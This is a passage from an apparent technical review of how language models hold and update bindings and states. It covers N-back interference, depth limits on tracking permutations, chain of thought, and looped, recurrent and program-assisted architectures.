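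In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. Performance fell with load, and recent items and the statistics of the series biased the answers. A two-layer transformer could learn to solve this kind of task perfectly, so the architecture doesn't make these errors inevitable. Xiong and colleagues concluded that pretrained models mix several items in overlapping representations and must suppress the irrelevant items. Removing some information about the items' content improved performance.

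Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested whether the models retrieve from the wrong position or misuse what they retrieve. The study gave 15 models series of 24 letters and measured their sensitivity, d′, which is the distance in standard deviations between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches, with 0 being chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 for N = 1 to 0.91 for N = 4. For N = 2, the models wrongly classified 79% of lures one place away from the target as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

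When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads usually attended to the right letter, and attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses for N = 2, 7% for N = 3 and 8% for N = 4. When a model mistook a lure for a match, its heads mostly attended to the lure, since that was the letter that matched. But a linear probe could distinguish lures from true matches almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.00 for N = 2, compared with 0.63 for the models' own answers.

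Gong then changed the models' internal activity. Making attention sharper in the three most important heads raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Removing half of the information about the identity of every letter except the target raised it by 0.60. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, this removal raised d′ for N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38. Removing a random set of directions of the same size had almost no effect. Gong also tried a version of Xiong and colleagues' intervention, and it raised d′ by a median of 0.11.

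These results fit parts of both theories. The letters keep their own positions, as the positional view says, but their contents interfere when several heads and layers add them to the vector that determines the answer. This is a form of superposition that makes the stored letters harder to use without erasing them. However, N-back requires the model to compare two letters, whereas a question about Bob only requires it to return one object. The intervention also requires knowing which letter is the target, so it identifies a cause of errors but isn't a practical fix.

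Models also fail to use information they have in other tasks, including the questions about neighbouring characters in *Slot Machines*. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* tested 15 leading models, which repeated lists of digits almost perfectly in order but failed badly at reversing them. Since the models could repeat the digits in order, the digits were available to them when they failed to reverse the lists.

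### An experiment to separate loss from failed access

No result so far shows how many errors arise when the model writes a binding, and how many arise later, as a list grows longer. Ravulapalli and Chadha propose changing one entity's address, or the later vector that represents its attribute, and predicting exactly which answer should change while the others stay the same. This would show whether the model uses the altered vector, but for questions the model gets wrong, the experiment also has to show what corrects the answer.

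Suppose that a model reads a list of twenty pairs and gets the fifteenth wrong. Researchers could find another list with the same pair in fifteenth place but different pairs around it, for which the model gets the answer right. They could then make two separate repairs to the failed run:

1. Replace the keys and values cached for the fifteenth pair with those from the successful run, and leave the model to form its own query.
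2. Leave the cache alone, and replace the vector at the last position with the one from the successful run, just before the layer that retrieves the answer.

If only the new cache entries help, the model stored the binding badly. If only the new query helps, the binding was stored but the model failed to find it. If neither helps, both storage and retrieval may be faulty, or the error may arise after retrieval. A probe at the last position could help identify errors that arise after retrieval.

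The choice of layer for the second repair matters because a vector from a later layer might already contain the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked for this by using an answer that didn't appear in the other text, and the same check would work here. Copying vectors from unrelated lists should not help, and the answers about the other nineteen pairs should not change.

Both repairs might also work on the same question, since improving either the key or the query can make up for a weakness in the other. The failure would then lie in the match between them, and "lost" and "not found" would describe the same error.

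## Do proofs about unlimited length matter for real inputs?

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can follow swaps among five boxes in texts of every length. But every real text is finite, and for any maximum length, a deep enough transformer can follow the swaps. The dispute is therefore over how many updates a model with, say, 32 layers can follow in one pass, and whether trained models fail near that limit or well below it.

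### Ten rounds for a thousand updates

The required depth grows so slowly that the proof may never matter in practice. If a model combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, ten rounds are enough for 1,024 updates, and twenty for more than a million.

Liu and colleagues' version of this construction needed different weights for each text length and left out the residual connections that real transformers have. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed both restrictions. They proved that one fixed set of weights is enough for texts of every length if the model repeats a block of eight layers once per round and then runs nine final layers. Much of the block is bookkeeping, such as determining whether each position takes part in the current round. This requires dividing the position number, which Merrill and Sabharwal do with a seven-layer routine. The block also has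 to erase old results before they interfere with the next round, because each layer adds to the residual stream.

An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so the round number can be built in and the bookkeeping shrinks. For a text of n symbols, it is enough to have

4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. That comes to 45 layers for 1,024 updates if each update is a single symbol. If each swap is a sentence of eight tokens, the text has 8,192 tokens and the formula gives 57 layers, although a model that first gathered each sentence at one position would need fewer.

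Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth trained models need. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations from A5, the even permutations of five items, and supplied the correct running result at every position. For each depth, they recorded the longest list that their best model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The results fitted

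depth = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8

so every 4.8 extra layers doubled the number of updates.

| Layers | Updates covered by the construction | Updates predicted by the fit to trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 24 | 16 | 313 |
| 32 | 64 | about 1,000 |
| 80 | 262,144 | about 1 million |

The last two rows of the fit extrapolate beyond the tested depths. The trained models could follow more updates than the construction because the construction has to be right on every list and may not be the most efficient one.

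Width was a poor substitute for depth. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven updates. By the fitted formula, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2^49 to match the 24-layer models.

### What trained models compute

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Belinda Li, Zifan Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas looked for the algorithm that trained models use. They mostly used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, and fine-tuned it on lists of 100 permutations of three or five objects. A model that used one layer for each permutation could process only 12, but these models learned to follow lists of about 100.

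The researchers ran two tests of whether the model combines updates in pairs. In that algorithm, all positions work at once, so position 100 covers updates 99 and 100 after one round, 97 to 100 after two, and 93 to 100 after three. For the first test, the researchers changed the first permutation in a list, ran the model on the changed list, and then restored the original vectors for the beginning of the list at one layer. If the model combines updates in pairs, information about the first permutation moves about twice as far along the list with each round, so bringing back the original answer should require restoring an exponentially longer stretch at each higher layer. For the second test, they trained linear probes to read the arrangement from each layer, and the share of readable arrangements should roughly double per layer. Both tests supported pairwise combination.

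Some models added a shortcut. Every permutation takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and a model can work out in its early layers which is true of the whole list by counting the odd permutations. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 arrangements, and the model has to use pairwise combination to choose among the rest. Models with the shortcut generally did worse on longer lists. The architecture and starting weights had the most influence on which algorithm a model learned, but reordering the training data was sometimes enough to change it. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign that models learned a constant-depth method, even for three objects, where one exists.

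All these models were nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then accuracy dropped steeply. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examines what a model can still track after such a drop. Zhang and Li trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on lists of 100 random permutations. With the 12 even permutations of four objects, a model identified the exact arrangement only 24.98% of the time from position 17 onwards. But the 12 arrangements fall into three classes of four, called cosets, and the model identified the right class 99.96% of the time. Within the class, its accuracy was no better than chance, which is one in four.

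Zhang and Li proved that a model that only counts how often each permutation occurs, ignoring order, can always identify the class, but on long random lists it can do no better than guess within the class. As expected, shuffling the earlier permutations hardly changed their models' predictions. With all 24 permutations of four objects, the class depends only on whether the number of swaps was even or odd, so each class has 12 members, and accuracy settled at about 1/12. The even permutations of five objects form a single class, and accuracy on those fell to 1/60. A model can reach 25% accuracy without any information about order, so that score alone is not evidence of partial tracking.

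Training the model for much longer helped little. After five million training steps on all 24 permutations of four objects, it tracked only the first nine updates, even by a lenient standard of 75% accuracy.

The TC0 argument can't explain this result, because a fixed depth is enough to track four boxes at any length. A solution exists, but training didn't find it. The argument does cover the even permutations of five items, and four-layer transformers that He and colleagues trained on that task tracked about 30 updates. The two studies differ in their training, but there is no sign here that four objects are easier to track than five.

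### Failures at short lengths

He and colleagues also compared depths. Their models had to give the running result in one pass and were trained with the correct result at every position. They followed about 8 updates with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives only about 31 updates for eight layers, and reaches 110 only with about nine more. Differences in training and measurement can evidently matter as much as a large change in depth.

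Transformers fail even earlier when trained on little data. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a broad and speculative preprint, reports a test with 10,000 training lists of 1 to 40 permutations of five objects. Transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4% of 40-permutation lists exactly right, even though that length was within the training range, and they got none right at length 100 or more. Merrill and Sabharwal used 10,000 times as many lists, and even their fit predicts that six layers would fail at about 23 updates. Varying the length may make the task harder. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn state tracking fairly efficiently for one fixed length at a time but need significantly more data to handle several.

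Pretrained language models can fail with as few as two events to combine. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave models lists of events, each a permutation of five items, and asked for the final state. Without written reasoning, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters was right on 296 of 299 lists with one event and on 2 of 299 with two. A 27-billion-parameter model got 3 of 100 right with two events, and it typically repeated the latest event as the new state. Lee and colleagues posed a similar problem in words, with four rotations of an object, and none of their Qwen3 models got more than 3% right without reasoning. The models did equally badly on groups that a fixed-depth transformer can handle.

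Combining two updates takes only one round, so these models had more than enough layers. They must not have learned a procedure for this task. Lee cautions that the proof about unlimited length doesn't establish why models fail on finite inputs.

Depth can still cause errors in a model that has enough layers. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Michael Mozer, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and Rosanne Liu argue that when a transformer updates its representation of a situation, and the new state depends on the previous one, it has to compute the new state in a deeper layer. Shallower layers at later positions can't use the result. Their example is a story about a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In earlier experiments on Gemma2-9B, the vector at "bank" was ambiguous in the shallow layers and represented a river bank only in deeper ones. When a later question mentions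 a cash machine, the shallow layers processing it don't have access to that interpretation, and the model may answer as if the story were about money.

Mozer and colleagues accept that a model can combine some updates, so that the depth it needs grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but they object that training may not find weights that do this. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments partly answer the objection, because their models learned to use their depth. However, those models were trained on 100 million examples of a single task with an answer at every position, and ordinary text provides no comparable training signal.

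### Writing the steps down

Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, adds both serial computation and memory. A result from the model's top layer becomes a token, which the next pass can read in its bottom layer. The written steps also stay in the context, where later passes can look them up.

A transformer can follow swaps if the number of steps it writes grows in proportion to the text length. Growth with only the logarithm of the length is too slow, since it keeps the transformer within TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. Repeating layers a logarithmic number of times would be enough, because each repetition updates every position at once, while each written step adds only one token.

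In the experiments of He and colleagues, small transformers that wrote down the running result after every update were always right on lists of up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). The extra tokens therefore helped only when they contained running results. Models that wrote down only some of the running results also stayed at chance. The proof doesn't explain that failure, since a four-layer model could follow about 30 updates in a single pass.

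Lee found that the 27-billion-parameter model that had failed with two events also improved when it wrote out its reasoning. It got 96 of 100 two-event lists right, and every list with 8, 16 or 32 events. It used about 230 to 250 tokens per event at these lengths. Errors accumulated on longer lists, and the model tracked every state correctly on 23 of 25 lists with 64 events, 6 of 8 with 128, and 1 of 4 with 256.

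Stronger models can track much longer sequences of updates. Lee also tested ten models on Korean texts in which five people swapped rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five texts right, while five of the other models got at most one. Sonnet's median reasoning length grew from 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps to 27,661 for 1,000, roughly in proportion to the number of swaps. Five texts per length is a small sample, and in one of the longest texts everyone happened to end up in their starting room.

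### Looping through the layers

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times before producing an output. This adds depth without adding weights. Whether it also adds memory depends on what the loop carries from one pass to the next.

In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, Haozhou Zhang compared two designs. A standard loop updates a vector at every position, so for n positions it carries n · d · p bits. A compressed loop carries only s vectors, called slots, and rereads the unchanged input in every round, so it carries s · d · p bits. Zhang proved that an ordinary program can simulate a compressed loop with little more memory than the slots occupy. The program computes each attention sum by going through the input one token at a time, then reuses the same working space. Extra rounds therefore take more time but hardly any more memory.

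A compressed loop with a small enough state therefore can't solve the hardest problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time, unless all such problems need very little memory, which most researchers doubt. Chain of thought can solve them if its text is allowed to grow as a power of the input length. The theorem doesn't apply to standard loops, whose memory grows with the text.

Zhang also ran two small experiments. In one, 16 cells each pointed to another cell, and the model had to follow up to eight chains of pointers at the same time. When it had fewer slots than chains, average accuracy was 4.1%, even though the loop ran for 16 rounds. A standard loop reached 99.9% with two, four or eight chains. A shortage of bits can't explain the low accuracy, because recording one of 16 cells takes four bits and a slot can hold far more. The models with fewer slots than chains apparently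 never learned to keep two chains in one slot, much as many language models have difficulty keeping two bindings at one token.

The other experiment tested static recall with gated linear attention. To reach 90% accuracy, the models needed a median state dimension of 8 for 8 pairs, 32 for 16 pairs and 64 for 24 pairs. The requirement varied widely between training runs, from 32 to 128 for 24 pairs, so the medians show only roughly how the state must grow with the number of pairs.

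Looping a fixed number of times also doesn't remove the limit on updates, because the state still moves upward with every update, as Mozer and colleagues note. Even with enough rounds, a model can fail. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, a looped transformer that ran once per permutation got 68.2% of lists right at length 40 and none at length 1,000.

### Carrying a state along the text

With a recurrent connection, the result at one position feeds into the computation at the next, so the chain of updates can be as long as the text. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a model that sends its output back into its own layers after every token. An eight-layer version trained on lists of up to 32 swaps among five objects reached 97.3% accuracy on lists of 256 swaps, compared with 0.8% for guessing. On lists of 64 swaps, accuracy fell from 100% with feedback after every token to 19.6% with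 feedback only once every four tokens.

The drawback is that such a model has to process its training texts one step at a time. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports a way to avoid most of this sequential processing. The researchers trained one recurrent model step by step, then used its internal states as targets for a second model, which could learn from all positions in parallel. After training on sequences of at most 16 permutations, the second model scored 96% on sequences of 32 and 65% on sequences of 64. An ordinary transformer of the same size performed at chance beyond 8 permutations, even with eight times as much training.

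These models make errors too, but their accuracy declines gradually. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, the accuracy of an LSTM (a classical recurrent network) fell from 99.9% at length 40 to 85.8% at length 1,000.

Merrill and colleagues tested recurrence at a larger scale by training Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model in which three of every four layers are recurrent. They compared it with Olmo 3, a similar transformer. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens, while the hybrid scored 76.9 with the same method of extending context and 85.0 with a different one. Neither benchmark isolates state tracking, so these results don't show that the hybrid follows swaps in ordinary text.

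Direct tests are less encouraging. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* contains problems with up to 64,000 state changes. Small models with recurrent layers, trained on these problems, generalised to much greater lengths on every type of update except those that refer to other variables, where they did so only to a limited extent. Small transformers couldn't learn that type even at the lengths they were trained on. Open pretrained models of every architecture, including hybrids, failed on it completely. Commercial models' scores fell sharply with length on the two harder types and were close to zero on the hardest problems.

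Earlier work had proved that a recurrent layer of the original Gated DeltaNet kind can't tell whether a count is even or odd, assuming exact arithmetic. But such layers learned the same benchmark's counting problems, and the researchers then proved that rounding can give a layer this ability. A limit proved for exact arithmetic therefore may not apply to real models, which round their numbers.

### Leaving the composition to a program

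A language model doesn't have to combine the updates itself. Lee used the model only to read each event, and a separate program looked up the combined effect in a 120-by-120 table. He calls this an exact-state layer, because the program makes no mistakes if the model has read the events correctly.

Reading has to be extremely reliable. If a model reads each event correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads 1,000 events without an error only 37% of the time. Lee trained a small classifier on the internal vectors of the 0.8-billion-parameter model, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The classifier read every event correctly in all 299 texts, each with 43,687 events. On a fresh machine, it passed 298 of 299 new texts. Its one error came at event 278 and left the recorded state wrong for the rest of that text.

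The method also worked through ordinary requests to commercial and open models. Seven models extracted the swaps from the texts about rooms, 50 lines at a time. With the program's help, all seven solved every text of 100, 300 and 1,000 events. Four had solved none of the longest texts by reasoning alone. For Sonnet 5.5, the median time for 1,000 swaps fell from 136 seconds to 10.

However, the texts were so easy to parse that a simple pattern-matching rule with no language model extracted the swaps just as well. On 500 comments written by people in software projects, a 4-billion-parameter model that Lee adapted to the task identified the recorded value in 68.8% of cases, compared with 61.0% for always predicting from past frequencies. In natural text, working out what changed may be harder than combining the changes. Lee's paper is a single-author preprint from a company, so the results need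 independent confirmation.

### Varying bindings, updates and depth separately

A model that loses track of bindings may have too few layers for the number of updates, suffer too much interference between the bindings, or have learned a poor procedure. Researchers could separate these causes by training models of different depths and measuring how errors grow when only T or only K increases.

If depth is the limit, then with five objects the longest list a model can follow should double with every few extra layers and barely change with width. If interference is the limit, errors should rise with K even when no binding changes, and extra layers should help little. If the learned procedure is the limit, changing the training data while keeping the architecture fixed should move the point of failure.

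Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Merrill and Sabharwal varied T and depth, but always with five items. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* varied the length of the list and the number of possible states independently. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) used five entities, trained models on 2 to 10 swaps and tested them on up to 80. This measures how well a procedure extends to new lengths. To find out whether depth is the obstacle, researchers would also have to train models on the longer lists, since a model may have enough layers for 80 swaps without having learned to use them.

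Comparing four objects with five on very long inputs would make the results easier to interpret. Four should be easier if the TC0 argument explains the failures, and about equally hard if training does. Researchers could also replace the swaps with sentences that overwrite a value, keeping T and the text length the same. The depth a model needs for overwriting doesn't grow with T, so if errors rise just as fast as with swaps, the more likely cause is interference from old values or the length of the text.

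K and T can't be completely independent, though. To combine swaps in pairs, a model has to represent the joint effect of a stretch of updates on all K boxes. That takes log2(K!) bits, which is about 7 for five boxes, 61 for twenty and 8,530 for a thousand. Kuratov and colleagues recovered far fewer than 8,530 bits, roughly 4,870, from one optimised vector of Llama-3.1-8B. With a thousand boxes, even a very deep model would probably have to spread each intermediate result over several positions, and we can't tell from the experiments with five items whether a model would learn to do that in training.
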